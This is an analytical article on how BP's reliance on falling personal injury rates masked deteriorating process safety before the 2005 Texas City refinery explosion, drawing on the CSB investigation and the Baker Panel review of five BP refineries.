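# Falling injury rates at BP before the Texas City and Deepwater Horizon disasters

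## Personal safety, process safety and the injury rate

Oil companies have long judged the safety of a site mainly by how often people get hurt there. By that measure, BP's refinery at Texas City, Texas, was doing well in 2004. When the head of BP's refining and marketing business visited that July, the refinery's managers reported a "best ever" injury rate, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). Eight months later, on 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit overfilled a distillation tower, flammable liquid shot out of a vent stack, and the vapour exploded. The explosions and fires killed 15 people and injured 180.

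The Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig working for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, also had a good injury record before its crew lost control of a well on 20 April 2010. Oil and gas surged up to the rig and ignited, and 11 people died.

Even if nobody falsifies the figures, an injury rate can carry very little information about explosions, because most of the injuries it counts come from a different kind of accident.

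### The companies, the investigators and the regulator

BP, one of the world's largest oil companies, is based in London. It had run the Texas City refinery only since its 1999 merger with Amoco, the previous owner. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, reported that BP employed more than 96,000 people in over 100 countries by early 2007. The panel described a company that managed its sites from a distance, giving plant managers wide latitude and setting their incentives through individual performance contracts. An executive who monitors a refinery from another continent depends heavily on a few numbers, and for safety at BP those numbers were injury rates. The 2010 Deepwater Horizon case also involves the safety record of Transocean, the drilling contractor that owned the rig and supplied most of its crew.

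The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American regulator of workplace safety, writes rules, inspects sites and fines employers. After the Texas City explosion it cited 301 wilful violations, and BP paid $21 million, then the largest fine in OSHA's history. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB), an independent agency created by Congress, investigates chemical accidents but does not regulate companies. Its Texas City team reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted 370 interviews. OSHA had relied on much the same measure as BP, concentrating its inspections on sites with high injury rates. The CSB criticized this approach because, in its view, it drew attention away from rarer and much larger accidents.

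BP set up the Baker Panel after the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB), five months after the explosion, urged it to commission an outside review. James Baker, a former US Secretary of State, chaired the panel. Its 11 members included a retired admiral who had run the US Navy's nuclear reactors, a refinery safety specialist from the steelworkers' union and several process safety experts. As the CSB pointed out, BP both formed and funded the panel. The panel had no power to compel evidence, and its charter required it to leave the causes of the explosion to the CSB and to apportion no blame. But it covered all five of BP's US refineries and reviewed more than 340,000 pages of documents. The CSB's report is the better source on what went wrong on 23 March, while the panel's is better on how BP thought about safety in general.

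### Two kinds of safety

Personal safety means preventing everyday injuries to individual workers, such as falls, cuts and vehicle accidents. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions, blowouts and releases of hazardous material from industrial equipment. For example, if an inspector slips off the ladder of a petrol storage tank and breaks a leg, that is a failure of personal safety, whereas if the tank overflows and the vapour catches fire, that is a failure of process safety, even if nobody is hurt.

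Whether an accident is classed as personal safety or process safety depends on the source of the harm, and some accidents are hard to classify. In September 2004 three workers at Texas City opened a flange on a pipe system that they believed was isolated. Hot water and steam burned all three, two of them fatally. OSHA's process safety standard applies only to listed hazardous chemicals, but industry guidelines use the term for all process hazards. The CSB followed the guidelines and classified the accident as process safety.

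The most important practical difference is frequency. A big refinery has some everyday injuries each year, so a change in the number can be informative. Major explosions are so rare at any one site that a period without one is very weak evidence of safety. Suppose a refinery has a 2 per cent chance of a major explosion each year, and neglected maintenance doubles it to 4 per cent. The chance of getting through five years without an explosion then drops only from about 90 per cent to about 82 per cent. Most refineries would have no explosion in that time, whether neglected or well kept. These figures are invented, but the same reasoning applies to any rare event. The Baker Panel added that process accidents often have unrelated causes, so even past accidents are a poor guide to the next.

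The two kinds of accident also differ in scale. An everyday accident usually hurts one person, while a process accident can kill many people at once and affect others outside the site. At Texas City, the authorities ordered 43,000 people to stay indoors, and the blast damaged houses three-quarters of a mile away.

Personal and process hazards also differ in who can control them. The hazard behind an everyday injury is usually close to the worker, and the protections are few and simple, such as a machine guard, a harness or training in what to look out for. The Baker Panel described such hazards as mostly being "at least nominally" under the control of the person at risk. Protection against process hazards involves many more parts, including alarms, physical barriers, procedures, supervision and the experience of operators. Engineers, maintenance planners and the people who set budgets all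 affect whether that protection works. The 15 people who died at Texas City were contractors working in and around temporary trailers, the nearest of them 121 feet from the equipment that released the liquid. They had no part in starting up the unit, and could not have protected themselves by taking more care with ladders or hard hats.

Finally, personal safety hazards are much easier to see than process safety hazards. A manager walking round a refinery can spot a missing handrail or a worker without goggles, but will not notice that a pipe wall has corroded to half its thickness, or that a level gauge gives a false reading, unless somebody has tested them. In August 2004 the process safety manager at Texas City told plant managers that process safety was easy to ignore because the accidents, though severe, were infrequent.

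The Baker Panel concluded that an effective system for personal safety does not ensure an effective one for process safety. That seems right, because the two involve different tasks with different budgets. A site can train every worker to clip on a harness and still fall years behind in testing its relief valves. There is still some reason to expect the two kinds of safety to move together. A company that is careless about ladders may well be careless about valves, and the panel believed that most accidents of both kinds have their roots in deficient management systems. An old theory, the accident triangle, goes further and holds that minor and serious accidents occur in a stable proportion.

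### How the injury rate works

The standard American measure is the recordable injury rate:

recordable injury rate = (recordable injuries and illnesses × 200,000) ÷ hours worked

A case is recordable, according to Creative Safety Supply's *OSHA Incident Rate Calculator*, if it requires medical treatment beyond first aid, leads to days away from work, restricted duties or a transfer to another job, or involves loss of consciousness or a significant diagnosed injury or illness. A cut that needs stitches is therefore recordable, but one that needs only a plaster is not. The rate is scaled to 200,000 hours, which according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics is what 100 employees work in a year at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks.

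Suppose that a site's workers put in 2 million hours in a year, roughly the work of 1,000 full-time employees, and suffer 10 recordable injuries. Then 10 × 200,000 ÷ 2,000,000 = 1.0, or one injury for every 100 full-time workers. A site a tenth of the size with a single injury gets the same 1.0, which is the point of the exercise: the rate lets a company compare large sites with small ones. (At the small site, of course, one more injury doubles it.)

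The lost-time injury rate uses the same formula but counts only injuries that keep somebody off work. If four of the ten injuries did so, the lost-time rate is 0.4. BP called its version the days-away-from-work case rate. A hand injury that puts a worker on light duties for a week counts towards the recordable rate but not the lost-time rate.

Both rates count cases regardless of severity. The Bureau of Labor Statistics bases the published US rate on "nonfatal injuries and illnesses", so a death doesn't change it. The CSB found that BP included deaths but counted each one the same as an injury. Three deaths at the imaginary site would add 3 × 200,000 ÷ 2,000,000 = 0.3 to its rate, raising it from 1.0 to 1.3. Three cuts that needed stitches would have the same effect. If the site had three deaths the next year but only six other injuries, its rate would be 0.9, which would look like an improvement.

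Events in which nobody gets hurt are a larger gap than deaths, because they add nothing to either rate, even when they come close to destroying the plant.

### Lagging and leading indicators

Many of the events that matter most for process safety hurt no one. A loss of containment is an unplanned release of material from the pipes or vessels meant to hold it, whether or not anyone is hurt. Refinery fires and explosions generally begin with such a release, but the material may disperse before anything ignites it, or an operator may close a valve in time. A release that could have caused serious harm but did not is a near miss.

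According to guidelines from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an engineering body to which BP belonged, near misses and similar warnings precede almost all serious accidents. The CSB relied on this claim in its analysis of Texas City. The claim is a good reason to record near misses, but it needs some caution because investigators who work backwards from an explosion will nearly always find a warning, and they do not see the sites where the same warnings did not lead to an accident.

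Safety specialists divide such measures into lagging indicators, which count failures that have already happened, and leading indicators, which track whether the safeguards against failure are being maintained. Both kinds can be used for either personal or process safety, though the two distinctions are easily confused.

| | Lagging indicator | Leading indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Personal safety | Recordable injury rate | Share of workers with up-to-date training in working at heights |
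| Process safety | Number of losses of containment | Share of equipment inspections done on time |

Near misses are lagging indicators, because something has already gone wrong by the time anyone can count one. The injury rate is a poor guide to the risk of explosions because it counts only past events, and mostly personal accidents rather than process safety failures. Replacing it with a leading indicator of personal safety would fix the first problem but still wouldn't measure process safety.

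Leading indicators can also mislead, because they measure something that people believe is connected with future accidents, and that belief may be wrong or the connection weak. The Baker Panel gave the example of overdue inspections. A rising share of them is a bad sign, but equipment can fail even when every inspection is up to date. The panel agreed with a recent proposal by Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, that companies use leading and lagging indicators together, so that a count of actual failures would show whether the safeguards being maintained were working.

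Refineries relied heavily on injury rates, in large part because they were convenient. OSHA already required employers to log injuries, and everyone used the same formula, so a company could compare its sites with one another and with its competitors. As late as 2007, the Baker Panel found that the United States had well-recognised lagging indicators for personal safety but none for process safety. The injury rate was therefore the obvious choice for a manager who wanted a single measure of safety, although it did not measure the risk of explosions.

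In 2003, before the Texas City explosion, Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer and a founder of process safety as a discipline, wrote that "The lost time rate is not a measure of process safety", a line that the CSB quotes. He had noted in 2001 that many of the accidents in one of his books happened at companies with very low lost-time rates, and that the low rates had led to complacency. His cases show that a serious process accident can happen at a company with a good injury record, but not how often this happens, because he chose cases in which an accident had occurred.

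## Texas City: what the refinery's records showed before the explosion

Texas City is open to the same objection as Kletz's cases, since the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) examined the refinery only because it had exploded. The agency's chair, Carolyn Merritt, said in ICIS's *BP Texas City explosion may lead to major changes in process safety* (2007), "we only investigate facilities that have already blown up." We can't learn from one refinery how often a low injury rate goes with a high risk of explosion, but we can learn what people there did with the rate, and the evidence on that is unusually good. BP voluntarily gave the investigators internal audits, emails and presentations. The investigators also tested the failed instruments, modelled the blast and studied computer records from five years of earlier startups. They said at the CSB's *BP American Refinery Explosion Public Meeting*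 (2007) that the inquiry was the agency's largest, and its first to examine how a company's safety culture had contributed to a major chemical accident.

### How the tower overflowed

The accident began in a unit that raises the octane of petrol. The unit included a 170-foot distillation tower that normally held about six and a half feet of liquid at the bottom. A gauge reported the level to the control room but could not measure above about nine feet. Two separate alarms should have sounded just below eight feet.

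Operators had shut down this part of the unit in February for maintenance. They reported that the gauge was inaccurate, dirt had obscured the sight glass (a window for checking the level by eye) and a pressure-control valve did not respond. According to the CSB, supervisors put off repairing the gauge until after the restart because the maintenance schedule left too little time. On 22 March a supervisor stopped technicians partway through their alarm checks for the same reason, then initialled the form to say the checks were complete.

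The night shift began filling the tower shortly after 2 a.m. on 23 March. One alarm sounded at 3:09, but the other never did. When the operators stopped filling it, the liquid stood at about 13 feet, above the range of the gauge. Operators routinely overfilled the tower at startup because the level tended to drop, and losing the flow out of the bottom could damage a furnace.

The day shift resumed filling the tower just before 10 a.m., with its outlet valve closed. The control room operator believed he had been told not to send liquid to the storage tanks, and the night shift's log entry was a single line. Liquid flowed into the tower for more than three hours without any draining out, while the gauge showed the level slowly falling. The gauge had been calibrated using data sheets that probably nobody had updated since 1975.

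| Time on 23 March | Level shown by the gauge | Actual level, as the CSB later calculated it |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 8.65 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 8.0 feet | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

The only supervisor on the shift with experience of the unit had left at 10:47 for a family emergency, and nobody replaced him. The control room operator was also running two other units. He and his colleagues were probably tired, having worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row.

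At about 1 p.m. the operators finally opened the outlet. This should have helped, but the liquid leaving the tower was very hot, and it passed through a heat exchanger that warmed the feed coming in. The CSB calculated that the feed suddenly became more than 150 degrees hotter. The contents of the tower boiled, swelled and spilled over the top into a pipe that ran down the outside. The weight of liquid in that pipe raised the pressure at its lower end from 21 to 64 pounds per square inch, and three relief valves opened.

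Relief valves keep a tower from bursting by releasing some of its contents, which most modern plants send to a flare to be burned. At Texas City, they went to a blowdown drum, a vessel with a tall stack open to the air. The drum was too small for the liquid and overflowed. The CSB estimated that about 7,600 gallons, nearly a full tanker truck, shot out of the top of the stack in just under two minutes. The liquid evaporated as it fell, and the vapour spread along the ground. It exploded at 1:20 p.m., most likely ignited by a diesel pickup truck idling about 25 feet from the drum.

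The people in the trailers were contractors doing maintenance on neighbouring units, and their work did not require them to be so close. Twelve of the 15 dead were in or near one trailer, which BP had put there in September 2004 before assessing whether the spot was safe. BP's own rules required a formal review before a restart, including a check that everyone who was not needed had left the area, but nobody carried out the review.

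The faulty gauge, the undersized drum and the badly placed trailers all remained in use until the explosion on 23 March without adding an injury to BP's figures.

### Two sets of figures

The CSB reported that the refinery's recordable injury rate, described in July 2004 as the "best ever", was one-third of the industry average before the explosion. On 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever".

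BP's *Health & Safety Data homepage* gives yearly totals for the whole company, which fell by more than 40 per cent, from 2,726 recordable injuries in 2000 to 1,513 in 2004. These are numbers of cases, not rates, and some of the drop reflects a change of definition, because the totals included illnesses until 2003. More importantly, BP's breakdown by business attributes 891 of the 1,213 fewer cases to exploration and production, the drilling side of the company. The series is therefore a fair picture of the trend that executives in London saw, but weak evidence about refining. The total fell again to 1,471 in 2005, the year of the Texas City explosion.

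The refinery also kept process safety figures. It counted losses of containment and tracked how many "action items" it had closed. These were repairs or changes that a hazard study, audit or accident investigation had called for, and the refinery's target was to close 90 per cent of them.

| Year | Recordable injuries, all of BP | Losses of containment, Texas City | Process safety action items closed, Texas City | Events at Texas City |
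|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2,726 | – | – | Over 80 hydrocarbon releases in 2000 and 2001 together |
| 2001 | 2,392 | – | – | |
| 2002 | 2,012 | 399 | 95% | Internal study warns of a major accident |
| 2003 | 1,604 | – | – | Internal audit finds the plant's condition "poor" |
| 2004 | 1,513 | 607 | 79% | $30 million fire; three deaths in two other accidents |

The figure of 80 releases comes from a 2002 BP study, while the later counts of 399 and 607 come from the Baker Panel. The two sources almost certainly define releases differently, because otherwise releases would have multiplied about tenfold in a year. Only the Baker Panel's two counts are comparable, and they show a rise of 52 per cent. Even that rise may partly reflect better reporting, since staff who start taking leaks seriously will record more of them.

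Other figures collected by the CSB suggest that the decline was real, because better reporting of small leaks would not produce any of them. By August 2004 the refinery accounted for $136 million of process safety losses that year, more than 90 per cent of the total for all BP refineries. An industry survey ranked Texas City 79th of 82 American refineries for how much of the time its equipment was available to run rather than down for maintenance. At the end of 2004 the site had closed only a third of the action items from its process safety investigations.

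The three accidents of 2004 were of different kinds. In March a furnace pipe ruptured and caused the $30 million fire. An inspector had recommended examining the pipework in 2003, but nobody had done so. In May a contractor died in a fall inside a tower, a failure of personal safety and the sort of event that the injury rate is supposed to help prevent. In September two workers died of burns from the pipe flange accident described earlier, which the CSB classed as a process safety accident.

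The most specific warnings came from the unit that later exploded. The CSB counted eight serious releases from the same stack between 1994 and 2004. Three were in February 1994, and one of those began when operators overfilled another distillation tower in the unit. The CSB's documents are inconsistent about how many of the eight the refinery's owners investigated, putting the number at none, two or three in different places. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid rose above the gauge's range in more than three-quarters of startups of the tower involved in the explosion, and stayed there for over an hour in nearly half. Operators did not report this, and managers did not check the data, which the computer had stored.

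### How BP used the injury rate

The process safety group at Texas City tracked inspections, relief valve tests and the closure of action items, so managers could have learned about process safety at the refinery. The group's figures had little influence because BP did not use them in the reports, contracts and bonuses through which it ran its refineries.

BP's safety policy required each refinery to report deaths, injuries, illnesses, oil spills and chemical releases. The thresholds for reporting spills and releases came from environmental rules, and the policy required no explicit measure of process safety. The head of each refinery was supposed to report to the group chief executive every year. In practice, the staff of the vice-president for refining merged the refineries' reports, and managers above him merged them again with those of other businesses. The refining and marketing report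 for 2004 that reached the chief executive described "real advancements" in safety but did not mention the three major accidents at Texas City or the three deaths.

Merging reports tends to remove detail, and here it removed more about process safety than about injuries. Injuries and hours worked can be added up across any number of sites and still give a meaningful injury rate. Process safety had no equivalent figure, so it was reported only as text, which someone at each stage could shorten or leave out.

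Managers' performance contracts, which affected their pay, had the same gap. The safety measures in them were deaths, recordable injuries, days-away-from-work cases and vehicle accidents. Financial results and cost reduction carried the most weight, while health, safety and environment together usually carried less than 20 per cent. The refinery's bonus plan gave 50 per cent of the weight to "cost leadership" and 10 per cent to safety. For 2003 and 2004 the only safety measure in the plan was the recordable injury rate.

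A change to the bonus plan provides a rough test of whether such weightings mattered, and is the nearest thing in the case to a before-and-after comparison. Until 2003, closing process safety action items counted towards the bonus. BP then removed that measure, and the refinery's process safety manager, who was following the closure rate at the time, said it had fallen since. The timing fits the drop from 95 to 79 per cent between 2002 and 2004. But this was one change at one site, and the refinery was also short of money and changing leaders often, so the bonus may explain only part of the drop.

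The refinery's safety programmes focused on the behaviour of individual workers. In 2001 its managers attributed 90 per cent of injuries to unsafe acts. In 2004 an expanded programme trained nearly all employees to watch one another at work and point out hazards, and they made 48,000 observations that year. They did not usually look at equipment, management decisions or other aspects of process safety.

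In early 2004, an internal audit found serious weaknesses across 35 BP businesses. In response, the chief executive for refining and marketing told managers to check compliance with BP's "Golden Rules", which mainly covered activities such as lifting, driving and working at heights. Texas City introduced a programme to enforce its rules and a policy for punishing people who deliberately broke them. After the deaths in September, its managers presented both to senior executives as the remedy.

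The clearest evidence that injury rates affected a decision concerns early 2005. BP's vice-president for health, safety and environment in refining said that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but did not because personal injury rates had improved. In the same period, the vice-president in charge of refining raised the site's bonus scores, which increased everyone's payout, although three people had died at the refinery the year before, two of them in a process accident.

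### How OSHA chose where to inspect

OSHA had known for 15 years that injury rates were a weak measure of the risk of catastrophe. In 1989 an explosion at a Phillips 66 plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 people. In its report to the President on the disaster, OSHA said that the petrochemical industry had fewer accidents than the rest of manufacturing by the usual measures. It promised to change how it chose sites for inspection to account for the risk of catastrophe.

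OSHA's process safety rules came into force in 1992. To enforce them, the agency devised a demanding type of inspection that could take weeks or months and covered both the management of a plant and its physical state. The CSB found that from 1995 to March 2005, federal OSHA inspectors carried out nine planned inspections of this type, none of them at a refinery. State agencies carried out another 48, six of them at refineries. Federal inspectors also carried out 21 unplanned inspections of this type at refineries, but these followed accidents, complaints or referrals and usually had a narrower scope.

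During the 1990s OSHA began to collect injury figures for individual sites. This let it target its general inspections more precisely and, in the CSB's view, probably led it to give more weight to injury rates. Such a system would not pick out a refinery with a third of the average injury rate. Texas City had one planned process safety inspection, in 1998, under a local programme. OSHA planned none there in 2004, although three workers died that year. In the 20 years before the explosion, OSHA recorded ten deaths at the site and collected $77,860 in fines.

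A shortage of specialists may explain this better than reliance on injury rates. An official in one of OSHA's Houston offices told the CSB that his team of three or four inspectors was the only fully trained and experienced process safety team in the country. With so few specialists, OSHA could not have inspected many refineries, however it chose them. By contrast, British inspectors visited all nine of their country's refineries every year, whatever their injury rates, and spent between 80 and 150 days on each.

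### Warnings and budget cuts

BP's managers knew a good deal more about safety at Texas City than the injury rate, and some of them knew that the rate was the wrong measure.

The earliest warning came from BP's refinery at Grangemouth, Scotland, which had a large fire and two other serious process failures within a short period in 2000. Britain's Health and Safety Executive investigated and published its findings in 2003. A year later, three of BP's senior process safety engineers, including the process safety manager at Texas City, published an article on the lessons. They warned that days away from work and other long-used measures are poor indicators of process safety, and recommended separate indicators for major hazards. The CSB found that a number of BP's managers, including executives, nevertheless knew little about the lessons from Grangemouth.

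A new director arrived at Texas City in 2002, thought the plant was "in complete decline" and commissioned a study. The study rated personal safety as excellent but found failings in maintenance, training and other parts of process safety, and raised "serious concerns about the potential for a major site incident". Executives in London received it two and a half years before the explosion.

In late 2004 the head of the refinery asked the Telos Group, a consultancy, to find out the "brutal facts" about its safety culture. The consultants surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112 people. Their report, delivered in January 2005, described "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". They said they had never encountered such intense worry among the people closest to the equipment, though three workers had died at the refinery shortly before, which may have heightened their fear.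 Workers thought that managers were "too worried about seat belts". The refinery's leaders accepted the findings and presented the main ones to two BP vice-presidents in February.

The refinery's safety plan of 15 March 2005 listed as a key risk that Texas City "kills someone in the next 12-18 months". This is a weaker prediction of the disaster than it looks, though people often quote it as one. After three deaths in a year, another within 18 months was likely even without an explosion, and the plan did not specify the kind of accident. The site's safety manager came closer to predicting the disaster in an email of 20 February, when he wrote that "we are on the verge of something bigger happening". According to the CSB, he meant a catastrophe.

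Another explanation is that BP's managers understood the danger and did not want to pay to reduce it. A second internal study in 2002, which a BP vice-president had requested after reading the first, found that maintenance spending at Texas City fell 41 per cent between 1992 and 1999. Amoco owned the refinery for nearly all of that time. The study concluded that the plant's poor condition was "clearly linked" to those cuts.

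After the merger, BP's chief executive called for a further 25 per cent cut in costs across the company. The head of another BP refinery thought the cut unsafe and refused to make it in full, but Texas City came close to the target. Its central training staff fell from 28 to eight. The unit that later exploded went from two control room operators to one, and in 2003 that operator took on a third unit.

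In late 2004 executives asked the refinery to cut another 25 per cent, this time from its 2005 budget. The head of the refinery argued that the cut was too deep and got less than half of it back. Texas City had made more than $1 billion in profit that year, more than any other BP refinery.

Amoco and BP also rejected safety improvements to the stack because of cost. In 1993 Amoco considered replacing all such stacks with safer equipment but dropped the plan because it would cost $400 million. In 2002 BP's engineers proposed connecting the unit's stack to a flare, but BP chose a cheaper option. Another project, to divert liquids away from the stacks, might have reduced the danger, but its budget grew from $6 million to $89 million, and in 2003 BP cancelled the part that covered this unit. The CSB concluded that a flare would have prevented the accident or made it much less severe.

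In its defence, BP could point to higher maintenance spending at the refinery, which rose by a third in 2003 and 2004, though much of the increase went on breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. An industry comparison also suggested that Texas City was already spending more on maintenance than similar refineries. The comparison did not account for how run-down the plant was, but a manager who relied on it could sincerely have believed there was room for savings.

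Lack of money does not explain everything that went wrong on 23 March. It would have cost very little to put the trailers further away, or to clear people out of them for the few hours of the restart. Repairing the gauge would have taken time, but it was not a major investment. A company that saw the danger clearly and merely wanted to save money would have taken the cheap precautions and skipped the expensive ones. BP skipped both. That suggests that many of the people involved did not think of the restart as something that could kill a trailer full of contractors, and a safety programme built around injuries would have done little to make them think of it. (The industry's own guidance was lax here too, since it set no minimum distance for trailers.)

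In November 2004, BP's managers at Texas City showed their own supervisors a slide headed "Texas City is not a safe place to work", so the injury rate had not misled them. Their mistake lay more in the remedy they chose. Their presentation described many process accidents, but the action they drew from it was that people should follow the rules.

In July 2004 the refinery's leaders told the chief executive for refining and marketing that they would rely where possible on people and procedures instead of new equipment, because this used less capital. They acknowledged that it left less room for human error. Training people to watch one another at work is cheap and can plausibly reduce everyday injuries within a year, while replacing corroded pipes is expensive and has almost no effect on the injury rate. A manager with a tight budget and a bonus that depended on costs and injuries therefore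 had two reasons to choose the training. The Telos consultants wrote at the time that personal safety got closer attention because it "counted" for or against managers during their own time in charge, whereas the consequences of neglected equipment might come later, under a different manager. Texas City had nine plant managers between 1997 and the Baker Panel's report in 2007.

It is harder to judge whether the injury rate misled the executives. The vice-president's statement about the decision not to intervene supports the view that it did, but the vice-president had a reason to say so after the disaster, because misreading a statistic sounds better than knowingly underfunding a dangerous plant. Still, before the explosion the executives praised the refinery's progress and raised its bonus, which would be odd if they expected a catastrophe. However, they had also received the 2002 study,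 and at least two of them had heard the Telos findings a month before the explosion. The injury rate was better news, in a form everyone in the company was used to, and it did not require them to spend anything. Most likely, the rate did less to hide the danger from them than to make a costly decision easier to put off. The CSB listed both the focus on personal safety and the lack of resources among the root causes, but did not rank them.

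### Whether the injury rate was accurate

The injury rate used above may have been too low, because workers had reasons not to report injuries. According to the refinery's safety plan of March 2005, the site was "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences". Many employees told the Telos consultants that they had felt blamed when they got hurt. BP investigated the March 2004 fire and concluded that incentives at the refinery might encourage people to hide mistakes. The bonus also depended on the injury rate, so a worker who reported a cut hand could reduce his colleagues' pay as well as get into trouble himself.

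This evidence doesn't show how many injuries went unrecorded. "Incidents" in the safety plan could mean leaks and near misses as well as injuries, and a brief release of vapour is much easier to leave unreported than a broken arm. The missing reports documented by the CSB were mainly of leaks and near misses, such as the three earlier releases from the stack that appeared in none of BP's databases. Much of the under-reporting may therefore have made process safety look better without affecting the injury rate.

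The treatment of contractors may also distort the figures. ISHN's *Murky stats mask deaths at U.S. refineries* (2005) reported that official figures showed no deaths at American refineries in 2002 or 2003, while a Houston Chronicle review found at least nine. According to The Texas Tribune, the federal count of deaths in the refining industry includes none of the 15 contractors killed at Texas City. BP's company-wide injury figures did include contractors, so this problem affects the industry's statistics more than BP's. But it adds uncertainty to any comparison with an industry average, including the claim that Texas City's rate was a third of the average.

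What the case shows depends on whether the injury rate was accurate. If Texas City had few injuries, it is a clear example of good personal safety alongside dreadful process safety. Bill Hoyle, who had managed the CSB's investigations and later advised the refinery workers' union, interpreted it that way. He said in Safety+Health's *A 'significant and disturbing trend'* that the refinery had a very low injury rate while its process safety programme was "in shambles". But if workers were hiding many of their injuries, personal safety may have been as bad as process safety. The case would then show that a company can make a measure unreliable by paying people according to it, and it would not be evidence against the idea that small and large accidents rise and fall together.

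The first reading has some support beyond the injury rate. The 2002 study called personal safety at the refinery excellent, and the 2003 audit, which was harsh about almost everything else, found it strong. Neither judgement is fully independent of the injury rate, because people assessing personal safety normally start with it. Deaths are a better check because they are hard to conceal, and the refinery's record on them was less favourable. It had 23 deaths in the 30 years before the explosion, including one from a fall in May 2004.

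## The Baker Panel's review of five BP refineries

The Baker Panel examined Texas City and BP's four other American refineries, which had had no comparable disaster: Carson in California, Cherry Point in Washington State, Toledo in Ohio and Whiting in Indiana. All five answered to the same executives, so comparing them is a way to check whether the reliance on injury rates was a local failing or a company-wide one.

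### Why the panel existed

Texas City had another two serious process accidents in the summer after the explosion. A hydrogen fire on 28 July 2005 caused $30 million of damage, and another equipment failure followed on 10 August. Both times, residents had to take shelter. A week later, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board called on BP to commission the panel. This was the agency's first urgent recommendation, and it came long before the agency finished its own investigation.

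BP announced the members in October. Besides those already mentioned, they included DuPont's former head of safety, a retired ConocoPhillips vice-president, a former member of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) and Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor who studies the safety of complex systems. BP could comment on the draft's factual accuracy, but the panel decided the final text. The report was harsh enough that BP's funding does not seem to have influenced it much. The CSB called the review "thorough, independent, and credible", but it was not a neutral judge because it had asked for the panel.

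The panel's conclusion about injury rates concerns how BP misjudged its risks. The panel did not find that this misjudgement killed anyone, because its charter left the cause of the explosion to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB). In March 2007, the CSB blamed the explosion on deficiencies "at all levels of the BP Corporation".

### Interviews, inspections and a survey

The panel toured each refinery, held a public meeting near each and interviewed more than 700 people. About 360 were hourly workers and contractors, and about 350 were refinery managers, supervisors and professional staff. The rest were mostly corporate managers, including BP's chief executive. Hourly workers spoke without a company lawyer or union official in the room, but BP's lawyers attended the interviews with senior managers. No one spoke under oath. BP withheld individual performance contracts and certain emails,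 and no one ran a general search of the company's email for the panel.

The panel reported seeing nothing to suggest that anyone at BP had acted in bad faith, and said it lacked the information to tell whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety. Given the limits of the panel's review, these statements do little to rebut the CSB's evidence on budget cuts, which came partly from internal emails.

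Between February and June 2006, teams of five or six process safety consultants spent two weeks at each refinery except Texas City. They compared equipment, records and working practices with federal rules, selected industry guidance and BP's own standards. At Texas City, the panel relied on an audit that BP had agreed to in its settlement with OSHA. The consultants examined samples, and once they had found a weakness in one area, they moved on to the next. This method is well suited to finding weaknesses but can't show how common they are.

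In May 2006, 7,451 of 10,298 employees and contractors (72 per cent) took part in the survey. Response rates ranged from 65 per cent at Whiting to 76 per cent at Texas City. For each of 65 statements, respondents could agree or disagree, fully or partly, or say that they did not know. The panel wrote the questionnaire itself because it could find no suitable one on process safety. It treated negative answers from about 20 per cent or more of a group as a reason for concern. This threshold was a judgement, and the panel set it stricter than is usual in workplace surveys because it considered unhappiness about process safety more important than unhappiness about a boss.

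### What BP's executives believed

The panel concluded that BP "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates as an indication of acceptable process safety performance". CBS News reported that the panel's summary statement called BP's emphasis on personal safety a central theme.

BP's executives followed the company's injury rates, which were better than the industry average and kept improving. John Browne, the group chief executive, told the panel that BP had believed its way of measuring safety was robust because it had a good record on the measures its industry normally used. BP had also issued a company-wide process safety standard in 2001 and later hired a group engineering director, and the executives apparently thought such steps were enough.

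Executives had performance contracts like those of their refinery managers. Before 2006, the contract of John Manzoni, who ran refining and marketing, had only one safety measure, the days-away-from-work case rate. Other managers' contracts also covered vehicle accidents, which made sense because driving accounted for 70 per cent of deaths among BP's employees and contractors in 2003. The panel objected to BP's neglect of process safety, not to its work on personal safety.

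BP's board received its safety reports through a committee on ethics and the environment. In mid-2003 the company's safety staff told the committee that they would start monitoring two process safety measures, overdue inspections and losses of containment. The next annual report included neither measure. It listed injury rates for personal safety, but for the condition of plant and equipment it listed only the number of major incidents and of events that could have become major.

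Others at BP besides its process safety engineers knew that injury rates were a poor way to watch for disasters. After the Grangemouth accidents, BP told Britain's safety regulator that the days-away-from-work rate could give "a false sense of security". In 2004 its internal auditors warned that refining and marketing relied too heavily on measures of past results, and the division's managers agreed that using these alone was inappropriate. The panel nevertheless wrote that BP's executive management understood only after the Texas City explosion that injury rates do not correlate with the state of process safety.

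Both accounts may be true, because the people who write to a regulator are often not the people who set targets. If so, "BP" in the panel's central finding refers to a fairly small group of executives. Much of the evidence about what they believed comes from the executives themselves, after the disaster. The contracts and the reports to the board are better evidence, because they show what BP measured and rewarded, whatever anyone believed, and most of them date from before the explosion.

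### How the refineries differed

The survey results varied widely between refineries. The table shows the percentage of operators (the people who run the equipment) whose answer reflected badly on process safety.

| Statement (paraphrased) | Carson | Cherry Point | Texas City | Toledo | Whiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers show by their actions that process safety is a high priority (disagreed) | 17% | 12% | 29% | 54% | 16% |
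| Operational pressure does not lead to cutting corners on process safety (disagreed) | 19% | 11% | 35% | 49% | 28% |
| In my work group, process safety comes second to production (agreed) | 21% | 13% | 33% | 42% | 20% |
| The culture here encourages people to raise process safety concerns (disagreed) | 8% | 1% | 23% | 30% | 9% |
| Workers don't bother to report minor process incidents and near misses (agreed) | 35% | 18% | 47% | 44% | 37% |

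Toledo did worse than Texas City on four of the five statements. That is some reassurance about the survey's timing, because one might suspect that people at Texas City gave gloomy answers only because their refinery had exploded the year before. Toledo's operators had no such reason. (We can't infer that Toledo was the worse of the two before the explosion. BP had given Texas City a lot of attention since then, and many people there told the panel that things were improving.)

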